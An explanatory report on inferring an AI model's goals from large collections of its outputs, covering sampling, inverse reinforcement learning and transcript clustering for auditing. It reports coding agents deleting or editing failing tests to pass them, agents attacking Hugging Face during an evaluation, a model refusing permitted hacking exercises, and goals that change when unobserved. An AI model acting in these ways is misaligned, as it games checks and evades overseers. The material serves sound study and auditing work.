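# Inferring an AI model's goals from large collections of its outputs

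## Outputs, tendencies and goals

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and companies build chatbots and coding agents on top of it. Training leaves the model with tendencies that nobody specified, and its developer may learn of them only by watching it work. One way to find them is to collect many of the model's outputs and look for patterns. An investigator may then try to infer from those patterns what goal, if any, the behaviour serves.

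In this report, a *corpus* is a large collection of a model's outputs, with or without the prompts that produced them. A *black-box method* uses only the model's inputs and outputs. A *white-box method* reads or changes the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, or its *activations*, the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text.

### How a model produces text

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a score. Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability that a prompt *x* leads to a particular output of *n* tokens is therefore a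 product:

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

A setting called *temperature* controls how adventurous the draw is. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) gives the usual formula for the chance of drawing a token *v* next, in which *z(v)* is that token's score, *T* is the temperature and the sum runs over every token *w* in the vocabulary:

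$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{z(v)/T}}{\sum_{w} e^{z(w)/T}}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 0. The software picks the first 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, 98% of the time at 0.5, and 73% of the time at 2. So a company that changes the temperature changes how often a behaviour turns up, without changing the model's weights.

Each output is one draw from a probability distribution over possible texts, and sending the same prompt again gives another draw. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for close reading of model outputs, repeats a prompt up to twenty times and reports how much the answers differ. A corpus contains many draws, usually from many different prompts.

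An *agent*, a model that runs in a loop with tools, involves a longer chain of draws. The model writes a command, software executes it, and the result goes back to the model as further text to continue. A *transcript* is the record of one conversation or one agent run. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, uses the term for a record of an agent's task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and whatever the tools returned.

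### From one output to a goal

Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a bug in a project where one of the tests, short programs that check whether the code does what it should, is failing. The agent usually repairs the code, but sometimes it deletes the failing test instead. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file" instead of fixing the bug.

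A single transcript in which the agent deletes the test shows that it can do this and had some chance of doing so in those circumstances, but gives almost no information about how large that chance was. One transcript without a deletion is also weak evidence about the agent's tendency, because an agent that deletes the test in 5% of runs will leave it alone in the other 95%. A deletion alone also doesn't show why the agent made it, since programmers also delete tests that are wrong or out of date.

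Counting deletions over many transcripts gives a *frequency*, and with it a sense of scale. But the number belongs to the corpus as much as to the model. If *q(x)* is the share of the corpus that comes from situation *x*, and *p(x)* is the chance of a deletion in that situation, the expected frequency is

$$r = \sum_x q(x)\,p(x)$$

A hypothetical agent deletes tests in half the runs where a test contradicts the agent's instructions, and never otherwise. If such contradictions occur in 2% of its ordinary work, a corpus of that work will show deletions in 1% of runs. A corpus made up only of tasks with such contradictions will show the same agent deleting tests in 50% of runs.

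A model's measured rate of cheating can vary widely with the task and the wording of the instructions. Zhong and colleagues altered the tests in existing programming benchmarks so that at least one test conflicted with the written specification. They told agents to give the specification priority and counted every pass as cheating, whether the agent had edited the tests or used some other trick. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, cheated on 76% of the tasks in a set drawn from large software projects and on 2.9% in a comparable set of short programming problems. On another version of the short problems, it cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time under instructions that told it to stop and explain any flawed test.

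Newer models are no less sensitive to their instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and a rule against cheating on it. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke the rule. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 44% (30 of 68) did. One model in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, never broke the rule.

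The behaviour is very rare in everyday programming work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) followed four coding agents through 504 steps of such work, and none of them added a marker to make the software skip a test. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes that coding agents had made to slow software. Of the 472 fixes that touched test files, 3 removed tests, and some of those removals may have been legitimate. These low figures are compatible with the high ones because few everyday tasks include a test that an agent cannot honestly pass. The agents also differed between studies, so the difference in tasks may not explain the whole gap.

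A *tendency* is a regularity in what a model does over a stated range of prompts. Unlike a frequency, it includes a prediction about untried prompts in that range. "The agent deleted tests in 1% of transcripts" gives a frequency in a corpus, whereas "When a test contradicts the specification and the agent has permission to edit test files, it deletes the test about half the time" describes a tendency that someone can check on new tasks. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) use the word *propensity* for much the same thing and separate it from *capability*, what a model is able to do. Any competent coding agent is able to delete a file, and its propensity concerns when it does so. They object to single summary rates because these shift with the mix of situations in a benchmark, and they found that propensities estimated on one benchmark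 predicted behaviour on held-back tasks.

Regular behaviour can still mislead if it results from how the investigator asks. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) argues this about personality questionnaires, where a model may favour one end of the answer scale regardless of the item. By the paper's standard, a measured disposition describes the model only if it reappears when the items, framing or task change. For the coding agent, this means testing it on other projects, with other wordings and other tools. Deletions that occur with only one set of tools may result more from the tools than from the model.

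A *goal* is an outcome that a model's behaviour is organised to bring about, and that predicts what the model does in new situations. Attributing a goal to a model does not imply that it is conscious. It does allow stronger predictions than attributing a tendency, because a single goal can explain behaviours that look different. For example, if an agent deletes a failing test because its goal is to make the tests pass, then an agent that cannot delete the test should try something else, such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. If the agent only had a habit of deleting inconvenient files, there would be no reason to expect this.

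Zhong and colleagues ran something close to this check when they reversed any edits to the tests before scoring. This worked especially well on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did not stop cheating by other methods. If a model that used to edit tests switched to one of those methods, that would be evidence for the goal. A fall in successful cheating, by itself, is just as consistent with the narrower habit.

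*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a formal measure based on this predictive idea, in the tradition of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Researchers posit a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and measure how well it predicts the agent's behaviour. Several goals may predict the same behaviour equally well, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) allows that there may be no fact about which of them a system really has. It also notes that a model that only talks gives researchers little to check its words against. A coding agent takes actions that can contradict what it writes, so its transcripts are more useful for this check than chat answers.

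### What the investigator may hold

How far up these steps an investigator can get depends on the material. A *passive corpus*, such as the 472 fixes, consists of existing outputs whose prompts the investigator did not choose. It reflects the situations in which the model was actually used, but the revealing ones may be rare, and without the prompts the investigator cannot work out how rare. An *elicited corpus* consists of outputs from prompts the investigator chose. The investigator can repeat a prompt, or change one sentence and hold everything else fixed, as Vaid did, but the invented tasks may never arise in real use.

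Many transcripts also contain *written reasoning*, or *chain of thought*, in which the model works through a problem before it answers or acts. A coding agent might remark in its reasoning that the failing test looks obsolete. Such a remark is uncertain evidence of motive, because the model generates its reasoning token by token, like any other output, and that reasoning may not reflect the computation behind the action. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in multiple-choice questions given to twelve reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model.

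The software picks each token at random according to the model's *token probabilities*. If a provider reveals these, an investigator can read off how likely the agent was to begin a delete command at a given point, instead of rerunning the task hundreds of times and counting how often it does. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class this as *grey-box* access, between black-box and white-box, and note that it gives more accurate estimates than sampling alone. An agent can arrive at a deletion by many paths, so the probability at one point is not the probability of a deletion somewhere in the run.

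White-box methods use the model's *internals*, which are its weights and activations. An investigator can look for signs of a behaviour that does not appear in the model's text, or alter the network and see what changes.

Authors use different labels for levels of access to a model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" for the access of a firm that runs someone else's model and holds its logs, system prompts and tool records but not its weights. Such a firm may have thousands of transcripts but no token probabilities.

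### Altered models and reading tools

This research often uses *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. It also often uses *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Investigators can compare a series of checkpoints to find when a behaviour appeared, and they can query a checkpoint without seeing its weights.

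Fine-tuning a model on one task can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found troubling behaviour on matters unrelated to code. This is called *emergent misalignment*, broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow harmful task. Researchers also train bad behaviour into models on purpose. A *model organism* is a model trained to have a known behaviour so that researchers can test whether a detection method finds it. For example, they could fine-tune a coding agent to delete failing tests only in projects written in one programming language, then give its transcripts to colleagues who have not been told about the behaviour.

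No one can read a hundred thousand transcripts, so investigators use other models to sort and label them. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a computer can group transcripts by subject or behaviour. An *LLM judge* is a language model that labels or scores another model's outputs, for instance by marking each transcript in which the agent removed a test. Judges make errors, which affect any rate calculated from their labels.

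*Model diffing* means finding systematic differences between two models, here by comparing their outputs. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods, one of which uses a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that splits a model's activations into many features, most of them inactive on any given text. These activations come from a separate "reader" model that processes the finished texts, so the investigator doesn't need access to the internals of the models being compared.

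### Why work from outputs alone

Researchers most often rely on a model's outputs because they have no access to its internals. Companies keep the weights of many leading models private, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), black-box access is typical of most third-party evaluations. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) predicts that black-box methods will become more desirable as competing developers disclose less about their systems. Someone comparing how two companies' coding agents treat failing tests will rarely have the internals of both, but can give both the same tasks. Because internals are often unavailable, Kempf and colleagues use only methods that work with query access.

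After an incident, investigators may have little besides records to work from. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that systems rarely preserve activations or the full text in a model's context, and that a provider may update a model without notice, so that rerunning the prompt no longer reproduces the event. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to one another, and on about 1,300 transcripts that included raw reasoning.

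Large collections of outputs can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Kempf and colleagues observe that an ordinary evaluation detects only what its designers built it to measure. The UK AI Security Institute encountered this problem when it tested nine models on 71 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. Such tests are usually scored by the share of exercises a model solves. When the institute's researchers examined the 6,390 transcripts, they found that one model had spent at least 30% of its attempts repeatedly refusing, often by typing an apology into the tool meant for submitting answers. The model never engaged with the exercise on those attempts, so its score reflected its refusals as well as its skill.

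## Why the same outputs fit many goals

Several goals usually fit the outputs an investigator already has, even if they predict different behaviour in new situations. The most precise account of this problem comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, the study of how to infer an agent's goals from its actions.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer writes a *reward function*, a rule that scores each step an agent takes, and trains the agent to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning is the reverse problem of working out the reward function from the agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell set out this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) with two uses in mind, copying skilled behaviour and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

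The theory describes the agent's surroundings as a set of states. In state *s* the agent takes an action *a*, and the environment moves to a new state *s′* with a probability that depends on both. For a coding agent, the state might be the project's files plus everything in the agent's context, and the action its next command. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Later rewards count for less, because a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The total for one run is

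$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total. Most of the results below assume that the investigator knows the agent's whole policy. A corpus is only a sample from that policy, so collecting more transcripts cannot remove the ambiguities that these results describe.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

Ng and Russell called the central difficulty *degeneracy*, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate three causes. One is the constant reward function, which gives every state the same score. Every policy is optimal for it, so no observation can rule it out. Another is that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change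 the agent's incentives. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard this as a choice of units, like counting in cents instead of dollars.

The remaining, more serious cause is that two reward functions can create different incentives but make the same policy optimal in the environment where the investigator observed the agent. For example, if a project's tests are accurate, an agent rewarded for correct code and one rewarded for passing tests may write the same code.

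Ng and Russell gave an exact condition for a reward function to fit an observed policy. For rewards that depend only on the state, the policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action *a*,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here *P*<sub>π</sub> is the table of probabilities of moving between states under the policy, *P*<sub>a</sub> is the same table for an agent that always takes action *a*, and *I* is the identity matrix. The product (*I* − γ*P*<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>*R* gives the reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. So the condition requires the policy's next step to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. Setting *R* to zero in every state always satisfies this condition.

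Some changes to a reward function preserve the optimal policy in every environment. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell described *potential shaping*:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The *potential* Φ can be any function of the state, as long as it is zero in states where a run ends. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. Every run from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount of reward, so the best policy stays the best.

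For example, let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 4 once a coding agent has located a bug and 0 at the start and the end. Locating the bug then adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to the reward. Finishing the task on the next step subtracts 4, which discounting reduces to 3.6, so the net change is zero. Only one of the two reward functions gives extra reward for finding the bug, yet both have the same optimal policies. An investigator therefore cannot tell from optimal behaviour whether the agent values finding bugs for its own sake. The 1999 paper also proved that, apart from positive rescaling, no other change to the rewards is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment.

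### What the investigator assumes about competence

Real agents make mistakes, so an investigator also needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how an agent chooses actions given its reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows exactly which reward functions remain indistinguishable under the usual behavioural models, even with unlimited data.

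If an agent is optimal and takes each of the tied best actions some of the time, an investigator can learn from its policy which actions are best in each state, but not how much better they are. The investigator therefore can't detect any change to the rewards that leaves the same actions best in every state. If the investigator sees only runs rather than the full policy, the rewards are even less constrained in states the agent never visits.

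A *Boltzmann-rational* agent takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones, with probabilities

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta A(s,a)}$$

where *A* measures how far the action falls short of the best one and β sets how reliably the agent chooses well. This is the same form as the temperature formula for drawing tokens. The agent's mistakes are informative. If it repairs the code 88% of the time and deletes the test 12% of the time, and β is 1, then repairing is worth about 2 units more than deleting. But if β is 2, the same percentages imply a gap of 1, so the estimate depends on knowing how error-prone the agent is.

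Skalse and colleagues found that two ambiguities remain when β is known. One is potential shaping. The other arises when an action's result is uncertain, because only the average reward matters. Suppose an agent reruns an unreliable test that passes half the time. A reward of 10 for a pass and 0 for a failure has the same average as a reward of 5 either way. The same two ambiguities remain for a third common model, in which the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

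These ambiguities do no harm while the environment stays the same, because all the candidate rewards lead to the same behaviour there, but they can matter a great deal when it changes. If the test starts passing 90% of the time, rerunning it is worth 9 under the first reward function in the example but still 5 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when a new environment responds differently to the agent's actions, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply almost any behaviour in the new environment.

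A wrong behavioural model adds further errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that even a mild mistake about the discount factor, or about how the environment works, can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose an agent can take a shortcut for a reward of 1 now or make a thorough repair for a reward of 2 after ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the repair is worth only 2 × 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.7 now, so the agent takes the shortcut. An investigator who assumes a factor of 0.99 will conclude that the reward for the shortcut is at least 90% of the reward for the repair, when the true figure is 50%, and so will mistake the agent's short-sightedness for a preference for shortcuts.

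### When competence is unknown too

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that an investigator cannot infer an agent's competence and goal together from behaviour alone, so joint inference does not remove the need to choose a behavioural model. They were writing about human preferences, but the argument applies to any agent whose rationality is unknown.

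"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" models an agent as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit, because one possible planner outputs π regardless of the reward.

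The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and argued that this favours the wrong pairs. Three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be:

- The agent has no preferences and just follows π.
- The agent greedily maximises a reward function that pays 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
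- The agent greedily minimises the negative of that reward function.

A program that contains π needs only a few extra lines to produce any of these. A sensible account, with realistic preferences and a detailed list of biases, has to contain more information. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language that makes the sensible account very short.

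Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner *p* and reward *R* fit the outputs, then the reverse planner and reverse reward also fit them, and their description is almost the same length. A coding agent that skilfully makes tests pass behaves exactly like one whose goal is to make them fail but which gets every decision backwards.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the original work on inverse reinforcement learning, questioned whether this matters in practice. He argued that when the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, it would be ridiculous to suppose that he was trying to lose and won by mistake. In *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*, Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but pointed out that he had tried to lose at chess to his young daughter without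 making it obvious, and had sometimes failed. People interpret such games correctly because they know what a championship match or a game with a child usually means. Armstrong calls such background beliefs about motives and rationality *normative assumptions*, and argues that observation alone cannot supply them.

He also suggested that language models have learned these assumptions from human writing. When he described a poor queen move by Kasparov in a $700,000 match, GPT-3 answered that Kasparov wanted to win. When he changed the opponent to Kasparov's daughter, it answered that Kasparov probably cared more about encouraging her. One commenter objected that what's missing is evidence from outside the behaviour, such as how the agent came to exist, rather than an assumption.

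Russell is right that we can dismiss the absurd explanations, but choosing between the plausible ones is harder. An agent that deletes a correct test may be a competent agent whose goal is to make the tests pass, or a less competent one that wants correct code and has misjudged the test. Choosing between these explanations requires estimating how often such an agent makes that kind of mistake. Evidence from other tasks can help, as can knowledge of the agent's training, which an outside investigator often lacks. A language model used as a judge will apply human assumptions, which may not suit a coding agent.

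### Watching the agent in several environments

Amin and Singh show that an investigator who assumes the agent is competent can narrow down its reward function by choosing several environments and watching it behave optimally in each. Every new environment adds constraints of the kind Ng and Russell described, and the reward function must satisfy all of them. If the investigator can freely change how actions lead from one state to another, a small (logarithmic) number of well-chosen environments is enough to identify the reward function, apart from its units and the constant reward that always fits.

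In practice, investigators cannot build every environment they want. When they must choose from a fixed set, Amin and Singh show that a simple procedure, picking whichever environment reveals the most at each step, comes close to the best possible choice. Investigators may also not need to identify the reward completely. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee that an inferred reward transfers to new ones, even if the reward remains partly ambiguous.

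All this assumes that the agent is optimal and has the same reward function throughout. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair produces the same behavior as the original in every environment, so adding environments cannot rule it out. For a coding agent of known skill, though, it is still sound practice to vary the tasks so that the candidate goals would lead to different actions.

### A thousand sessions and two goals

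Suppose an investigator has transcripts of 1,000 sessions with a coding agent and is considering two possible goals for it, "write correct code" and "make the tests pass". In 990 sessions the tests are accurate, and both goals predict the same behaviour. In the other 10, a test is faulty and the agent could game it by using a trick to pass it. "Write correct code" predicts gaming with probability 0.1 in each of these sessions, to allow for mistakes, and "make the tests pass" predicts it with probability 0.9. The agent games the test in 7 of the 10 sessions.

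The *likelihood ratio* compares how probable the two goals make what happened. Treating the sessions as independent, the investigator multiplies the ratios for each one:

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^{7}\left(\frac{0.1}{0.9}\right)^{3} = 9^{7-3} = 9^4 = 6{,}561$$

The evidence favours "make the tests pass" by 6,561 to 1. The 990 ordinary sessions each contribute a factor of 1, so they don't change this ratio, and neither would another 99,000 like them. Only the other ten sessions affect it. An investigator who read 100 of the 1,000 transcripts at random would have about a 35% chance of missing all ten.

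To turn the likelihood ratio into a probability, the investigator first multiplies it by the odds they would have given before seeing the sessions. Someone who had thought "make the tests pass" a thousand times less likely than "write correct code" would now put it at about 87%, if those were the only possibilities. The result depends heavily on the number of gamed sessions. With five, the ratio would be 1, and with six it would be 81. If the seven gamed sessions all involved the same faulty test in the same project, they might count as little more than one observation, which would multiply the odds by 9.

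The ratio also doesn't show that the winning goal is a good description. The ten results are 4.6 times more probable if the model simply games faulty tests 70% of the time than if its goal is to "make the tests pass". The better fit is unsurprising because the 70% was chosen to match the data, but it shows that the ratio between two goals can be overwhelming even when the investigator has left out a better explanation.

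A third possible goal is "write correct code when someone is watching, and make the tests pass otherwise". If someone observed every session, and the agent could tell, this goal predicts the same outputs as "write correct code" throughout the corpus. The likelihood ratio between those two is therefore 1, however many sessions the agent gamed. With seven gamed sessions, both fit the corpus much worse than "make the tests pass". If the agent had gamed none, the likelihood ratio would have favored "write correct code" over "make the tests pass" by 9<sup>10</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, to 1, but the third goal would have fit equally well. In either case, the corpus wouldn't show what the agent does when unobserved. The third goal is worth taking seriously because researchers have trained models that behave normally until a particular trigger appears. To test for it, the investigator needs sessions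 in which the agent has reason to think that nobody is watching.

### Goals as predictions

In Dennett's view, people attribute goals because doing so predicts behaviour well. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people predict what bears will do as the climate changes, whether or not bears hold that belief.

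This view makes some of the ambiguity harmless. If two reward functions predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, someone who only wants predictions can use either. This holds even for the agent that has the opposite goal and plans backwards, as long as its planner stays the same. If training made that agent more competent, its goal would matter again, because a better planner with the opposite goal would start to behave in the opposite way.

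It is easy to find a goal that fits a model's outputs. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) define what it means to treat a system as if it had beliefs and were trying to bring about some event. They prove that every system allows at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial, and that in general a system allows many. They consider this a strength of their approach because the observer chooses whether to describe a system this way. Finding a goal compatible with a corpus is therefore weak evidence that the model has that goal, unless the goal also leads to predictions that could turn out wrong.

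Even an investigator who knows an AI's goal may be unable to predict its behaviour, because behaviour also depends on beliefs. Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned their effects perfectly for its usual patients. Treatment A succeeds for 60% of these patients and treatment B for 40%, and the investigator knows what outcome the AI is trying to maximise. The AI will now treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two accounts of how blood pressure affects the outcome, both of which match all the existing data. Under one, A would succeed for 80% of the new patients and B for 20%, while under the other, A would succeed for 40% and B for 80%. The investigator cannot tell which account the AI has learned, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

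Past behaviour still narrows the possibilities. Assuming that an AI acts optimally and has correctly learned the effects of its actions, Bellot and colleagues derive an exact criterion for when an observer can rule out a decision in a new situation. This is more likely to be possible if the new conditions were common in the old data. It can also be unclear why a coding agent deleted a test, because it may have believed the test was wrong. Separating motives from beliefs in such cases takes further evidence, including experiments that change one suspected reason at a time.

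### Trying it on language models

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) use inverse reinforcement learning to train language models. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they extract rewards from example text and use them in fine-tuning. Any reward that produces good text is sufficient for this purpose, but an auditor has the harder task of finding the reward that explains an existing model.

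Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover the reward functions of two small models with 70 million and 410 million parameters (adjustable weights). They first trained the models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew what the correct reward was. For each model, they then fitted a reward function that scored its outputs after this training higher than its outputs from before. The recovered functions told toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger.

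Joselowitz and colleagues found the ambiguity that the theory predicts. They saved the reward function after each of 60 rounds of fitting on the smaller model, and they highlight eight that performed similarly well, with F1 scores above 0.80 (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms). Some of the eight mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers regard this variety as useful because a developer can choose whichever function suits the task. But it is a problem for someone trying to learn the model's own goal, because choosing a function that way reflects the developer's preferences.

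Training a fresh copy of the smaller model with the recovered reward cut its probability of toxic output on one set of difficult prompts from 12.38% to 6.15%, compared with 6.71% for the original reward. The larger model's probability barely changed, falling from 23.65% to 22.29% with the recovered reward and to 22.16% with the original.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, replace the single answer with a probability distribution over reward functions. Their method turns each output into a list of numerical features, φ, and looks for a list of weights, θ, that says how much each feature counts. If *o*<sup>+</sup> comes from the trained model and *o*<sup>−</sup> from the earlier version, the probability that the reward function prefers the trained model's output is

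$$P(o^+ \succ o^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,\theta\cdot(\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-))}}$$

where α is a fixed constant. The method starts with a broad spread of possible weights and narrows it over five rounds of data. On a model with about a billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B, the logarithm of a measure of the remaining volume was −196 after single-round fitting and −897 after the full sequence, though accuracy was similar. That sounds like a collapse to a single answer, but volume shrinks quickly when there are many dimensions. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers. If the method used one weight for each, the typical variance of a weight fell only from about 0.91 to 0.65, which leaves a good deal of room for different reward functions.

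The most informative test trained a new model on the inferred reward. A model trained on the first-round reward exploited its flaws, avoiding toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and breaking off abruptly. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, without these failures. So the first-round reward described the existing outputs reasonably well but led to quite different behaviour when a model optimised it directly. On a second task, helpfulness, the inferred reward picked the right output in 72.5% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 72.9% for a model with eight times as many parameters.

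Both experiments were easier than a real audit. The models were far smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers could compare them with copies from before the relevant training. The researchers also took text features from the models' own internals, so the methods as run were not purely black-box. A separate model could supply those features instead. Most importantly, the researchers knew what kind of goal to look for. Their methods search only among weighted sums of features of single outputs, so they cannot find a goal that no such sum can express. For example, the goal "make the tests pass when nobody is watching" depends on the situation, so a method that scores the text alone would miss it.

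## Clustering transcripts by meaning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from candidate goals, or at least a list of features that a goal might depend on. An investigator with a hundred thousand transcripts may have neither. *Clustering* sorts texts into groups by similarity, without anyone having to define the groups beforehand.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a system called Clio to cluster its users' conversations by meaning. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) wanted to learn how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations. Their paper, *Clio*, describes a design that several later projects have reused or adapted.

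### From transcripts to named groups

Clio works in six steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it in one or two sentences. A typical question is what the user wants the assistant to do.
2. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm groups the answers whose lists are close together.
4. Claude names each group after reading 50 answers from inside it and the 50 nearest answers outside it, so that the name fits the group but not its neighbours.
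5. Claude sorts the groups into broader categories, and repeats this until only a few dozen or fewer remain at the top.
6. Analysts browse the result as a map or a tree, which they can colour by other information, such as how often Claude refused.

In the fifth step, thousands of names may not fit into Claude's context at once, so Clio embeds the names and descriptions, gathers about 40 similar groups at a time, and has Claude propose parent categories for each batch. Claude then merges duplicate proposals, assigns every group to a parent, and renames each parent to match the groups assigned to it.

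Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the result with public conversations. In one, a player asks why their crew in a Roblox game would want to play ranked matches while the top crews are online. The conversation falls in a group named "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings" and, two levels higher, in "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment". A reader who sees only the top level would not guess that the conversation was about a game.

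Clio is cheap to run. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that it costs $48.81 to process 100,000 conversations, including $45 for the first step. It also sorts conversations by topic accurately. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations covering 20 known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the correct topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, it assigned 84% correctly.

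### How the algorithms draw the groups

Clio uses *k-means*, which divides texts into a number of clusters, *k*, that the investigator chooses. It starts with *k* centres, often at random positions, and assigns each text to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. This reduces the total squared distance between texts and their centres:

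$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{x\in C_j}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

where *C*<sub>j</sub> is a cluster and *μ*<sub>j</sub> its centre. K-means works best when clusters are compact, roughly round and similar in size. It puts every text in exactly one cluster, even a text that resembles nothing else in the corpus.

*Density-based* clustering instead finds crowded regions separated by emptier space. In the standard method, DBSCAN, the investigator chooses a distance and a minimum number of neighbours. A text with at least that many neighbours within that distance is a core text, and DBSCAN puts core texts within that distance of each other in the same cluster. It then adds any other texts within that distance of a core text and leaves the rest unassigned, as "noise". The investigator doesn't choose the number of clusters, and the clusters can have any shape, but the same distance and minimum have to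 suit the whole corpus.

An auditor might prefer DBSCAN because it can label a strange transcript as noise, where someone may read it, instead of assigning it to the nearest large cluster. But if one kind of conversation shades gradually into another, DBSCAN can link them all into one huge cluster. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations do form such a continuum, and that k-means worked surprisingly well for dividing it into neighbourhoods. For the hierarchy, they also tried HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that works across many levels of density, but they preferred the categories that Claude produced.

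### Topic and conduct

Embeddings of whole transcripts tend to group them by subject, because most of the words in a transcript are about its subject. Suppose a coding agent works on a payroll program and a weather app, and runs into a failing test twice in each. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the problem in this invented example. The first reflects the project, and the second reflects what the agent did.

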